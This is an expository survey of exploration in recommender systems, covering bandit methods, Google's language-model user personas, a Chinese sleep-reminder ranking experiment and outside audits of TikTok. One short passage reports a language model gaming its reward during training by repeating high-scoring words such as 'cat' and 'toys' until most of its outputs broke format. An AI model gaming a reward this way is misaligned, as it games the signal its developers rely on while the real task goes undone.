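Hu and colleagues also conclude that the removal reduced watch time among the most active viewers, a small minority who account for about 42% of all viewing. Their figures support a weaker claim, that these viewers responded differently from everyone else. The most active viewers' watch time fell by only about 0.1%, a change that chance could easily produce. The number of video categories they watched fell by about 0.2%, which is statistically significant but tiny.

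Pinterest's test compares two groups of users whose collections are the same size. One group sees nothing created after the start of the test. The other sees new material but loses an equal amount of material chosen at random. In 2025, Gudmundsson and colleagues found that the group with new material had 18.5% more shopping sessions and roughly 2% to 4% more sessions of other kinds. This is better evidence that new items are worth having, although some of the gain may come from newness itself, since shoppers need products that are still on sale, whether or not exploration found them.

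### Adding uncertainty to the ranking score

The reserved places gave exploration the same amount of room in every feed. Su and colleagues also built exploration into the ranking model, using the neural linear bandit. Thompson sampling requires an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is, which a neural network that predicts whether a viewer will finish a video does not normally provide.

The network takes in facts about the viewer and the video and passes them through several layers of calculation. The last layer produces a list of 128 numbers, written φ, that summarises the viewer and video together. An ordinary ranking model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, m. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), turns the score into a probability.

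To measure uncertainty, the system also keeps a record of the pairings it has learned from, in a table of 128 rows and 128 columns:

Σ = εI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

Each training example adds one term, in which the list φ multiplied by itself makes a full table. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ε is a tiny constant that helps to keep the later calculation stable. The variance of the score for a new pairing is

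v = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

This variance is small if the system has learned from many similar pairings and large if it has learned from few. It doesn't depend on whether viewers finished the videos. The constant σ² controls how much the system explores. The team set it to 10, which gave variances about as large as those from measuring how much five models' predictions differ, a method that takes much more computation.

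When a viewer opens the feed, the system draws a random score for each candidate video from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, converts each score into a probability, and ranks the videos by probability. Inverting Σ takes a lot of computation, so the system does it once per training run instead of after every example.

Suppose φ had only two numbers, one for cooking and one for astronomy, and the training data held 100 examples of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). With σ² set to 1, the variance is 0.01 for a cooking video and 1 for an astronomy video. The network predicts a 60% chance that the viewer will finish the cooking video (m = 0.4) and a 33% chance for the astronomy video (m = −0.7). About two thirds of the draws fall between 57% and 62% for cooking, and between 15% and 57% for astronomy. The astronomy video gets the higher draw about 14% of the time. A video about the chemistry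 of baking, with features (0.5, 0.5), would have a variance of about 0.25. The method can therefore estimate the uncertainty for a video it has never shown, which a separate bandit for each video can't do.

On the real platform, the system was more uncertain about newer and less popular videos. Uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity. Its correlation with how active a viewer was came to only 0.02, so the extra exploration favoured unproven videos but not viewers the system had less data on.

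Su and colleagues tested the method for six weeks in an ordinary A/B test, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive feedback on fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The method widened viewers' interests only slightly. They responded positively to 1.25% more topics, or about one extra topic for someone who previously responded to 80.

The number of satisfied daily users also rose. A larger collection can't explain this, because 0.3% of users are too few to change which videos succeed across the platform. Su and colleagues suggest that people found new interests and that viewers of short videos like fresh material. If so, exploration helped viewers directly, and the slower benefit of a larger collection would add to that. In a separate test that split users and videos together, the method raised the number of videos passing 100 interactions by 5.33% and the number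 passing 1,000 by 5.66%, far smaller gains than the reserved places had achieved.

Pinterest tried a version of the neural linear bandit that adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of using a random draw. Gudmundsson and colleagues compared it with a simple rule whose bonus shrinks the more an item is shown. On one part of the site, the bandit produced 5.83% more engagement with new items than the simple rule. The team still uses the simple rule at an early ranking stage there because it is easier to run and interpret.

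Better predictions helped more than either rule. Pinterest's ranking models relied heavily on each item's past engagement, so they underestimated new items. Giving the models better information raised engagement with little-tested items by 18.5%, while the bandit raised it by 5.3%. Taobao's models, by contrast, overestimated viewers' interest in unfamiliar categories. A platform needs to know whether its predictions are too high or too low before it decides how much to explore.

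### Letting a few viewers explore for the rest

How much exploration reduces engagement also depends on who sees the exploratory videos. In *Online Matching*, Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested a system on YouTube that tried out new videos on up to 2% of traffic and added the best ones to the candidates for everyone else. In the larger version of the test, satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% in the exploration traffic and rose by 0.15% in the rest. Weighted by the size of each group, the loss is about 0.004% and the gain about 0.147%. Over several weeks, users with the system were 0.04% more likely to use YouTube on a given day than users without it.

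Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, explored creators instead of individual videos. The system in *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a network linking viewers to the creators they recently engaged with. The Personalized PageRank algorithm takes random walks along these links to find creators similar to those a viewer already likes. Filters then remove creators the viewer has engaged with before and those with low-quality videos. Thompson sampling chooses among the remaining creators separately for each viewer, counting each video the viewer engages with as a success. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of what viewers saw.

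This approach helps because a viewer's response to one video is also evidence about the creator's other videos. A viewer needs to try far fewer creators than videos, so even one person's responses can be enough to learn from.

The team split users into four groups by whether they saw exploratory videos and whether their recommendations came from a model trained on responses to such videos. It compared the other three groups with the group that had neither.

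| What users had | Strong creator connections | Strong connections with new creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos and the model trained on them | +3.50% | +0.85% | No significant change |
| Only the model trained on them | No significant change | No significant change | +0.28% |
| Only the exploratory videos | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |

A viewer has a strong creator connection if they engaged with the same creator at least a set number of times within a set period. A four-week test measured the effect of seeing exploratory videos separately from the value of the data they produce. Viewers who only saw the videos engaged less, while those who only benefited from the data engaged more. Su and colleagues found a similar benefit over three months when they trained one model on data from users who saw exploratory videos and another on data from users who did not. The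 first model made viewers more satisfied, and its advantage grew over time.

Facebook's evidence for new interests is weaker than the 3.50% increase in strong connections suggests. Connections with new creators are a subset of these and rose by only 0.85%, so at least three quarters of the overall increase must have involved creators who did not count as new. Some of these may have been creators the viewer found early in the test and kept watching, since a creator stops counting as new after recent engagement. Meta did not publish how recent that engagement must be, so it is hard to say how many viewers developed a lasting new interest.

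### What small creators do with a larger audience

Su's reserved places seemed to encourage creators to make more videos that succeeded, and the Asian platform tested this effect directly. For two weeks in March 2022, it gave more weight in its rankings to videos by 480,048 small creators and changed nothing for another 480,353. Hu and colleagues report that the first group received 265.65% more showings and uploaded 5.87% more videos. Viewers liked and commented on the two groups' videos at about the same rates, so the extra output does not seem to have lowered quality.

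New followers rose by 289.81%, only slightly more than the extra showings would produce if viewers followed these creators at the usual rate. About half of the extra followers went to roughly 1% of the creators, who were already the most watched in the sample. The extra exposure helped small creators as a group, but most were still small at the end of the two weeks.

The platform divided only creators into groups for this test. A boosted video displaces another video in the feed, which may belong to a creator in the comparison group, so the test could exaggerate the benefit. Hu and colleagues think this effect was minor because the experiment covered less than 1% of the platform's traffic. They recommend showing small creators' videos mainly to active viewers and limiting them for everyone else, but no one has tested that policy. It also assumes that active viewers watch less when these videos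 disappear, and the data support that assumption only weakly.

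## Language models that suggest a viewer's next interest

Google's 2021 reward for new topics could only multiply responses that viewers had already given, so another part of the system had to find the first video on an unfamiliar topic. A language model has learned from text how subjects relate, so it can suggest such topics before anyone's viewing history points to them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does this on an unnamed video platform with billions of users. For each viewer, a language model writes a short description of the viewer's interests, called a persona, and adds related interests that the viewer may not have shown.

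### Earlier versions

The idea goes back to *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (Christakopoulou, Lalama et al., 2023), in which a Google team wanted a model to describe people's interests the way those people would. One person they interviewed began with "gardening" and ended up at "designing hydroponic systems for small spaces". The team's algorithm went through a viewer's history one video at a time, adding each video to the group whose keywords it matched best or starting a new group if none was close. A language model then named each group. The team left using these names to make recommendations for later work.

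Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, used a language model to suggest new topics to viewers of a short-video platform, choosing from a fixed list of 761. Given two topics from a viewer's history, the model suggested a third. In one training example, a viewer of videos about buses and tropical fruit went on to watch videos about sharks. Running the model for every request would have been too slow and expensive, so the team ran it in advance on all 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs and stored the answers in a table. This limited how much of a viewer's history the model could use, since a table for three past topics would need about 441 million entries.

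After training on a random sample of viewers' moves between topics, the model also suggested a few topics far more often than the rest. The team reduced this imbalance by training the model on ten examples for every topic. In live tests, the system showed people more videos from topics new to them than any existing system it was compared with, and watch time rose.

Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, found a similar bias in an offline test on 10,000 users of a film, television and sports service. They compared profiles written by a language model with a simple average of the descriptions of everything a person had watched. With the written profiles, each person's list of ten recommendations was about 4% more varied, but all the lists together covered about 80% fewer titles. A language model can therefore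 help a system look beyond a viewer's habits and still steer everyone towards the same popular titles. Wang and colleagues report no such measure for the personas.

The written profiles predicted later viewing better only for the 18% of users who did not return to anything they had watched before. For them, a list of 100 recommendations included 9.5% more of what they later watched, while for everyone else it included 10.2% less. The researchers call the first group explorers, but that group would include someone who just moved from one crime drama to another.

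Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that Google had put its table of topic pairs into regular use by April 2025, but that some of its suggestions had no logical connection to what viewers had watched. The team first tried rewarding the model directly for suggestions that viewers liked. The model learned to repeat high-scoring words such as "cat" and "toys", and the share of its answers in the correct format fell from over 99% to 2%. The team then had the original model produce five times as many suggestions and trained a second model on viewers' reactions to choose among them. Viewers responded better to the chosen topics, which were slightly less novel.

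### How the system writes and uses a persona

The 2026 system describes interests in free text instead of using a fixed list. It sorts a viewer's recent videos into groups and gives the model a few titles from each. For one viewer, the model returned only "bengali tv shows" when the titles were ungrouped, but named particular series when they were grouped. Titles worked better than the videos' own descriptions, which often contain promotional text and copyright notices.

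For each group of videos, the model names the viewer's interest and explains its choice, then suggests three related interests that would be new to the viewer. For a group of bread-making videos, it might name "sourdough baking" as the known interest and suggest milling flour, the chemistry of fermentation and building clay ovens as new ones.

Viewers never wait for the language model. When someone opens the site, the system looks for a stored persona. If the persona is missing or out of date, a background job writes one for the next visit. For each request, the system picks one known interest and one new interest at random. An existing recommendation model then searches for videos that suit the viewer, but only among those related in meaning to the chosen interests. These videos compete with those from every other source in the ordinary ranking stage.

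The team chose at random so that viewers would not keep getting the same top interests, and so that older interests could resurface.

In offline tests, grouping videos by keywords gave better descriptions than grouping them by how they look and sound. The live system grouped them by look and sound, so its results may understate what personas can do.

### A small model trained on a larger one's answers

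Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, two of Google's larger models, wrote clearly better summaries than the smaller Gemini Flash, but Ultra did no better than Pro. Running Pro for billions of viewers would cost too much. The smaller models were useless without extra training. Gemini Nano, the smallest, completed both tasks in the required format only 0.07% of the time.

The team therefore used knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher" model. The teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote personas for tens of thousands of viewers who had agreed to the use of their data. It worked in several steps, naming and refining the known interests and the new ones separately. The team discarded answers with the wrong format or number of interests, then trained the students to produce the remaining answers in a single step.

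| Model after training | Correct format | Match with the teacher's summaries | Creativity against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 99.08% | 0.328 | −0.018 |
| Gemini Flash | 99.68% | 0.345 | +0.023 |

For the last column, another language model compared the student's new interests with the teacher's and judged which were more novel and creative. Wang and colleagues say that Nano struggled to suggest such interests and was probably too small for the task. They used it in the live test anyway, because Flash would have been slower and more expensive. The live test therefore relied on the weaker model for exploration, though newer models of Nano's size may well do better.

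### Small gains over a month

The live test ran for more than 30 days and compared viewers with personas to an equal number on the existing system. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. The number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics by 0.03%. All four gains were statistically significant.

The team points out that such percentages add up to a great deal of viewing for a company with billions of viewers. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half a day. Someone who engages with 80 topics would gain 0.03 of a topic, or one extra topic for every 31 such people. Su's method of adding uncertainty to the ranking score had raised a similar measure by 1.25%, though against a different baseline.

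Wang and colleagues attribute the wider range of topics to the new interests. But every viewer in the treatment group got videos for both known and new interests, so the test can't separate their effects. A revived old interest could also count as a lasting topic. Separating the effects would require one group that received only videos for known interests and another that received only videos for new ones.

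Most of the extra satisfying watch time came from casual users. One of the team's explanations is that casual users tend to have fewer interests, so a random pick is more likely to match one they care about. This suggests that much of the gain came from known interests. The team also reports that people who watched a video suggested by their persona visited more often afterwards. This is weak evidence that the suggestions brought them back, because people who watch more of what a feed offers probably return more often anyway.

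### Shown less often, watched more often

Videos fetched for new interests were shown 40.91% less often than videos fetched for known interests, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch one when it was shown. Overall, viewers therefore watched about a third fewer videos for new interests than for known ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking models do poorly at recommending unfamiliar videos, and that the new interests led to topics a traditional system misses. If so, viewers would like to see more of these videos. But viewers saw only the ones the ranking model already scored highly. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, call the distortion from this kind of filtering selection bias.

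Suppose the system fetches 100 videos for each kind of interest, and the ranking model shows only those with at least a 40% predicted chance of being watched. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Videos fetched | Shown | Watch rate of those shown | Watch rate the others would have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known interests | 60 | 50% | 30% |
| New interests, if the ranking model is accurate | 35 | 57% | 10% |
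| New interests, if the ranking model rates them too low | 35 | 57% | 45% |

Both versions of the new interests come close to Google's figures, with 42% fewer showings and a watch rate 14% higher. If the ranking model is accurate, it correctly holds back the other 65 videos, and the new interests are worse on average than the known ones (26% against 42%). If it rates those videos too low, viewers are missing some they would have watched as readily as many they are shown. The two published percentages don't show which case is true.

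Researchers who study discrimination call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give the example of police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Each driver's chance is either 1% or 75% in one group, and either 1% or 50% in another. Searches succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, although the police hold both to the same standard. A success rate describes the average case above the cut-off, but whether the cut-off is fair depends on the cases near it. The informative number for Google would be the watch rate of new-interest videos that just missed being shown. The company could measure it by showing a few of them at random, along with known-interest videos that also just missed.

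An earlier Google design relied on a similar comparison. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model to suggest a different narrow topic within the same broad subject, based on frames from a video. They based the design on platform records in which viewers were more satisfied with videos from these neighbouring topics than with videos from the same topic. Those records also cover only videos the system had chosen to show.

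Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Pinterest's underestimates of new items fit Google's interpretation, but Taobao's overestimates of unfamiliar categories don't. Of the high-scoring videos that Taobao recycled and showed, 85.9% came from categories the viewer had not seen recently. Fan and colleagues report that viewers watched these videos at 1.03 times the platform's average rate. Videos from another source of unfamiliar content, which did not select by score, reached only 0.77 times the average. Selecting by score may therefore account for much of the appeal of unfamiliar videos.

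A small experiment that did not use a platform's ranking model also found that people preferred videos matching their known interests. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 people gave an AI agent their YouTube history. The agent searched YouTube for ten videos that matched their known interests and ten that matched interests they might have but had not shown there. Without knowing which were which, people wanted to watch 61.5% of the first set and 45.3% of the second. This result is the reverse of Google's, but 15 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the agent chose videos differently from Google's system.

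### New to the system or new to the viewer

The 13.6% figure shows that people will watch some videos on topics a language model inferred from their history, but not that they had never thought of those topics. The model is given only a few titles from each group, and the system drops groups with too few videos, so the viewer may already have watched a few videos on a "new" interest. And, as in Google's 2021 experiment, a topic that is new to the system may be an old hobby of the viewer's.

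Google surveyed thousands of viewers, but only about the known interests in their personas. More than 80% said the label summarised their videos very or extremely closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. It did not ask viewers whether the new interests were unfamiliar, or whether they could have searched for them.

In the experiment with 15 people, when the agent also received their Google searches, Amazon histories and Twitter activity, the share of new-interest videos they wanted to watch rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. The share for known interests rose only from 61.5% to 64.6%. The extra data helped most with interests missing from people's YouTube histories, and they may have already searched for some of those interests.

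## A sleep-reminder campaign that changed a Chinese video feed

A platform can also uncover viewers' hidden interests by accident. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people it was late and time to sleep. It ranked these videos higher in the early hours for a random group of users. Those users spent more time on the app late at night than other users, and a smaller difference remained eight weeks after the campaign ended.

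In their paper on the experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the campaign gave the recommender system information about people's tastes that it had not got from ordinary viewing. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker.

### One boosted video per person

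From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a constant to the ranking score of every reminder video when someone in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. Other videos could still rank above a reminder if their scores were higher. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the boost changed at most one of roughly 3,200 videos over the eight days.

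The campaign's public purpose was to help people sleep, but the platform also wanted to see how a change in ranking affected users and later recommendations. It put 10% of its users in the treatment group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 untreated users, all active on the first day.

Reminders reached 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, where the videos could still appear without a boost. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among these people, the two groups saw reminders at almost the same rate and spent about the same time on the app, as expected if the boost worked only at night.

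### Eight weeks of extra late-night use

During the campaign, the treatment group spent 2.18% more time on the app than the control group, and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Users of the platform average 1.8 hours a day on the app, so a 2.18% increase is a little over two minutes a day.

These figures include the four fifths of the treatment group who never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on people who saw one only because of the boost, and report that their late-night use rose by about 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares the extra time with the late-night use of the average user, counting those who are asleep at that hour. If the people the boost reached normally spent three times as long on the app at night as the average user, the same extra time would be a rise of about 31%.

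The next table shows results for the whole treatment group after the campaign. It uses weekly data, so the campaign-week figures differ slightly from the daily figures above.

| Week | Extra time on the app | Extra time between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| 1 week later | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 8 weeks later | No significant difference | 3.6% |

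By the eighth week, some people may have been moving their viewing to later hours instead of adding to it.

The reminders may have worked as intended for people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign. In this group, late-night use was about 2.4% lower among those in the treatment group than among those in the control group, but the difference is only marginally significant and could easily be due to chance.

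### Forced exploration

The proposed explanation is that some viewers would enjoy celebrity videos but seldom get any, so the system has little evidence of this taste, and the feedback loop keeps its estimate of their interest low. The boost adds a celebrity video that the system would not have chosen to such a viewer's feed. If the viewer watches it, the system raises its estimate and shows more similar videos, and the viewer's responses to those provide further evidence. When the boost ends, the higher estimate remains.

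Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. In bandit algorithms, the term means a deliberate rule, and *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2023) gives a simple version. The algorithm counts the rounds since it last tried each option. If any count reaches a set limit, the algorithm tries that option. Otherwise it makes the greedy choice. With a limit of 50, a feed that had shown 50 cooking videos in a row would have to show an astronomy video next. The limit usually rises over time, which serves the same purpose as lowering ε in the epsilon-greedy rule.

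Such a rule keeps trying every option. The campaign showed each person only one kind of video, at most once, and the platform chose that kind for its message about sleep.

### The inaction zone

Ordinary viewing also produces some evidence, but it had not corrected the system's estimates. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a platform changes its recommendations only when the expected gain outweighs the retraining, engineering work and internal approval the change may require. They use the term "inaction zone" for the range of estimates too close to the current one to justify a change. Similarly, restaurants may keep their prices the same after a small rise in costs because new menus cost money to print.

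In a simple version of their model, the amount a person watches is 1 − (ideal share − actual share)², where "share" means the share of celebrity videos in the feed. If a viewer's ideal share is 40%, but the system estimates it at 10% and fills the feed accordingly, the viewer watches 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

Suppose also that the evidence behind the system's old estimate has a weight of 80 points, that an ordinary week adds 20 points and that the campaign week adds 80. The new evidence points to the true figure of 40%, and the system averages the old and new figures by weight. If the resulting estimate of the ideal share is m, the expected gain from changing the feed is (m − 0.10)², minus 0.01 for making the change.

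| | Weight of the new evidence | New estimate | Expected gain | Celebrity share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 20 / 100 = 20% | 16% | 0.0036 | Stays at 10% |
| Campaign week | 80 / 160 = 50% | 25% | 0.0225 | Rises to 25% |

With a cost of 0.01, the inaction zone covers every estimate within 10 percentage points of the current one. The ordinary week leaves the estimate inside the zone, but the campaign moves it outside, so the feed changes. The viewer then watches 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, about 7% more than before, and keeps doing so after the campaign ends. If the viewer's ideal share were only 20%, the campaign would raise the estimate to 15% and the feed would not change. On this account, a short campaign changes feeds mainly for people whose tastes the system had badly misjudged.

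The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. Four ordinary weeks would add 80 points of evidence, the same as the campaign, and would move the estimate out of the zone on their own. A system can therefore stay in the zone for long only if ordinary viewing carries almost no information about the neglected taste, or if the system discards old evidence before it can build up. The model leaves out this gradual buildup because it has only one period between the original feed and the decision to change it. Luo and colleagues present the cost as a simplification and do not claim that anyone could measure the threshold in a real system.

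### What changed in the feed

Luo and colleagues could not see the system's estimates of people's tastes, so they checked the videos it recommended for signs that those estimates had changed. The table shows seven of their 38 categories. The last column gives the change relative to the control group, so a rise of 3.9% would take a category from 4% of the feed to about 4.16%.

| Category | Videos recommended per day, control group | Change in share of the feed over the next eight weeks |
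|---|---|---|
| Games | 17.5 | +3.9% |
| Anime | 15.8 | +2.5% |
| Sports | 7.3 | +1.3% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 8.4 | +0.6% |
| Education | 2.7 | No change |
| Science and law | 2.2 | −0.6% |
| Books | 3.5 | −2.4% |

The biggest gains tended to be in categories that, before the experiment, had appeared unusually often in the feeds of people who watched a lot of celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had revised its estimate of users' tastes.

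The small rise in celebrity entertainment doesn't fit this explanation well. If the campaign had revealed a hidden taste for celebrities, that category should have been among the categories that grew most. Because the treatment group watched more overall, the number of celebrity videos in its feeds rose by more than their share did, but only by about one extra video every five or six days, while games gained more than one a day.

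Late-night viewing could produce a similar pattern even if the platform discovered nothing about viewers' tastes. The platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, so if it recommends more games and anime after 1 a.m., people who stay on the app then will see more of them. Comparing only the two groups' daytime feeds would help separate the two explanations.

Luo and colleagues also divided users into five equal groups by how much celebrity content their feeds had contained in the week before the campaign. They expected the middle groups' feeds to change most, because the system would have some but not conclusive evidence that these users were interested in celebrities. The celebrity share of the feed rose by 1.71% in the middle group, 1.13% in the next group up, and 0.62% in each of the two lowest groups, and did not rise in the highest. This is the pattern they predicted, but none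 of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. Even the middle group's rise was only about one extra celebrity video every nine days.

### Novelty, advertising and habit

The effect lasted for weeks and reached unrelated video categories, so the novelty of a celebrity telling people to go to bed is a poor explanation. A novelty effect should have centred on the reminder videos and faded when the campaign ended. The same evidence counts against the idea that the reminders only made the app more noticeable for a while.

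Advertising is harder to rule out, because each reminder may have advertised celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues tested this by separating what the system recommended from how people responded. The treatment group played a larger share of the videos it was offered in almost every category. If advertising had caused this, the increase should have been largest in categories related to celebrities, but they found no significant relationship between the increase and a category's link to celebrities. They interpret the general increase as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

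The reminders might also have made people like the platform more as a whole. This is less likely because time spent on its live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

They reject habit as an explanation because it would have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. This argument is less convincing, because a week of staying up later could set a later bedtime, which would bring both more late-night use and the different videos that the app recommends then.

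Luo and colleagues also argue that one video in 400 is far less exposure than advertising normally needs to have such wide effects. But the learning explanation also starts from a single clip of less than thirty seconds, so it has the same difficulty. It works only if the clip set off a chain in which each newly recommended video supplied evidence for the next.

### Data shared between the groups

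As in other ordinary A/B tests, the treatment group's responses may have changed the control group's feeds. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, describe an experiment on another large platform in which one group received more recently published content. The control group began to consume more of it too, although its algorithm had not changed. The experiment assigned whole countries to each group to reduce the chance that people were just copying their friends.

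Luo and colleagues argue that any such leak would shrink the difference between their groups, making their estimates a lower limit on the true effect. The theory in Li's paper supports this if the platform's usual system explored too little. When a greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, its regret stops growing, so a test can make it look better than the exploring one even though it would do worse on its own. In the sleep experiment, the treatment group did better despite any such advantage for the control group.

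The leak was probably small, since only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each person's recommendations depend mostly on their own history. If so, the lasting difference between the groups must also have come mostly from individual histories, and the explanation again depends heavily on the effect of one reminder per person.

### Reminders inside and outside the feed

When a reminder appears as a video in the feed, the system can treat watching it to the end as a sign that the viewer wants more like it. A pop-up from a separate app gives the feed no such signal. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested pop-ups and two other methods for a week with 104 people who used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, their app either suggested a break in a pop-up, made the videos gradually harder to see or made the phone vibrate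 more and more. The pop-up got people to stop fastest, but it soon lost its effect on those who didn't stop straight away. The study compared the three methods only with one another, so it does not show how much any of them reduces total use.

TikTok has also put videos in its feed that suggest taking a break. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. In them, an executive called these videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". A separate prompt after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok says the lawsuit quotes outdated documents out of context.

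The Chinese campaign went further in the wrong direction, because it raised the use it was meant to reduce. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns deliberately to find tastes their systems have missed, but acknowledge that this conflicts with protecting users' wellbeing. The campaign worked well as exploration, since people were more likely to watch the app's recommendations afterwards. But much of the extra viewing took place between 1 and 5 a.m., and viewing that replaces sleep counts as a success under an engagement measure. The campaign's effect on users' wellbeing is still unknown.

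According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, and the company needs to introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. If a platform shows those breaks as videos in the feed, it would be wise to keep viewers' responses to them out of the data used to train its recommender system.

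## TikTok's feed measured from outside

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies or from researchers with access to a platform's internal data. People outside TikTok can't see why its system chose a particular video. They can ask users for their viewing records or run a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts follow scripted behaviour while researchers record what the feed shows. Both methods show that TikTok's feed responds quickly to what a viewer watches, but they give very different figures for how much of the feed matches a viewer's known interests.

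### Labelling videos in donated records

European privacy law requires companies to give people a copy of their own data on request, and TikTok lets its users download theirs. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2024), Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues paid 347 users up to $20 each to donate their records, which covered 9.2 million views.

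Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used these records in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) to estimate how much of the feed exploited known interests. They examined the first 1,000 videos watched by each of the 220 donors who had watched at least that many. The median donor watched about 90 videos a day and would take about 11 days to reach 1,000.

The team wrote a rule with seven conditions and labelled a video "exploit" if it met any of them. One condition makes two others redundant, so the rule amounts to five. A video is "exploit" if it

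- has the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos,
- shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the viewer liked,
- shares a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the viewer watched to the end,
- shares a hashtag with any earlier video that the viewer saved as a favourite, or
- shares a hashtag with any earlier video whose creator the viewer followed.

All other videos count as "explore". The team first removed hashtags that don't indicate a video's subject, such as #fyp (short for "For You page", TikTok's main feed), and grouped similar ones. The table applies the rule to the first five videos shown to an invented viewer.

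| Video | Creator | Hashtags | What the viewer did | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | #baking #bread | Finished and liked it | Explore | No earlier video to match |
| 2 | Ben | #football | Skipped it | Explore | Nothing in common with video 1 |
| 3 | Chloe | #baking #cake | Stopped halfway | Exploit | Shares #baking with video 1 |
| 4 | Ben | #travel | Skipped it | Exploit | Same creator as video 2 |
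| 5 | Dev | None | Finished a lesson on pastry | Explore | No hashtag to match |

The exploit share is two out of five, or 40%, but two of the labels are doubtful. Video 4 counts as exploitation even though the viewer skipped Ben's only earlier video. Video 5 was probably recommended because of the viewer's interest in baking, but the rule can't detect that without a hashtag.

The rule labelled a little over half of the real users' videos "exploit". Vombatkere and colleagues swapped videos at random between users' feeds to see how often the rule would do this by chance, and it still labelled about 20% "exploit". They therefore concluded that TikTok exploited known interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos. The most likely figure is near the middle of that range, because if 40% of videos were true exploitation and the rule mislabelled a fifth of the other 60%, the measured share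 would be 52%.

The "explore" label is less informative because it covers every video the rule could not match. For example, a video that TikTok chose because similar viewers engaged with it can suit a person closely without sharing a hashtag or creator with anything they have watched. The team acknowledges that its method may therefore understate personalisation.

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows do the most to personalise a feed. They compared the users with the highest exploit shares (74% on average) with those with the lowest (31%). The first group liked 14% of their videos, and the second liked 3%. Videos from creators they followed made up 30% of the first group's viewing and 2% of the second's.

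This evidence is weak because the rule uses likes and follows. Someone who likes more videos gives the rule more hashtags to match, so their exploit share would rise even if TikTok ignored likes. The viewing records also contain only each video's address and the time of viewing, so they don't show whether a video came from the main feed or from TikTok's separate feed of followed accounts, which some of these users may have opened more often.

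### Bots with one or two interests

For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a sock-puppet audit, using bots programmed to favor certain topics as viewers. They ran 42 bots on TikTok's website for about a week each. Fourteen were set to favor gaming videos, 14 food videos and 14 both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the bot's assigned topics. If it did, the bot liked the video, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

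The team used a statistical method that finds the point where a rate changes sharply, and took that point as the moment TikTok began to amplify the bot's interest.

| Bot's interest | Videos before amplification began | Matching share of all videos | Correlation between matching share and hashtag variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% | −0.92 |
| Food | 140 | 52% | −0.80 |
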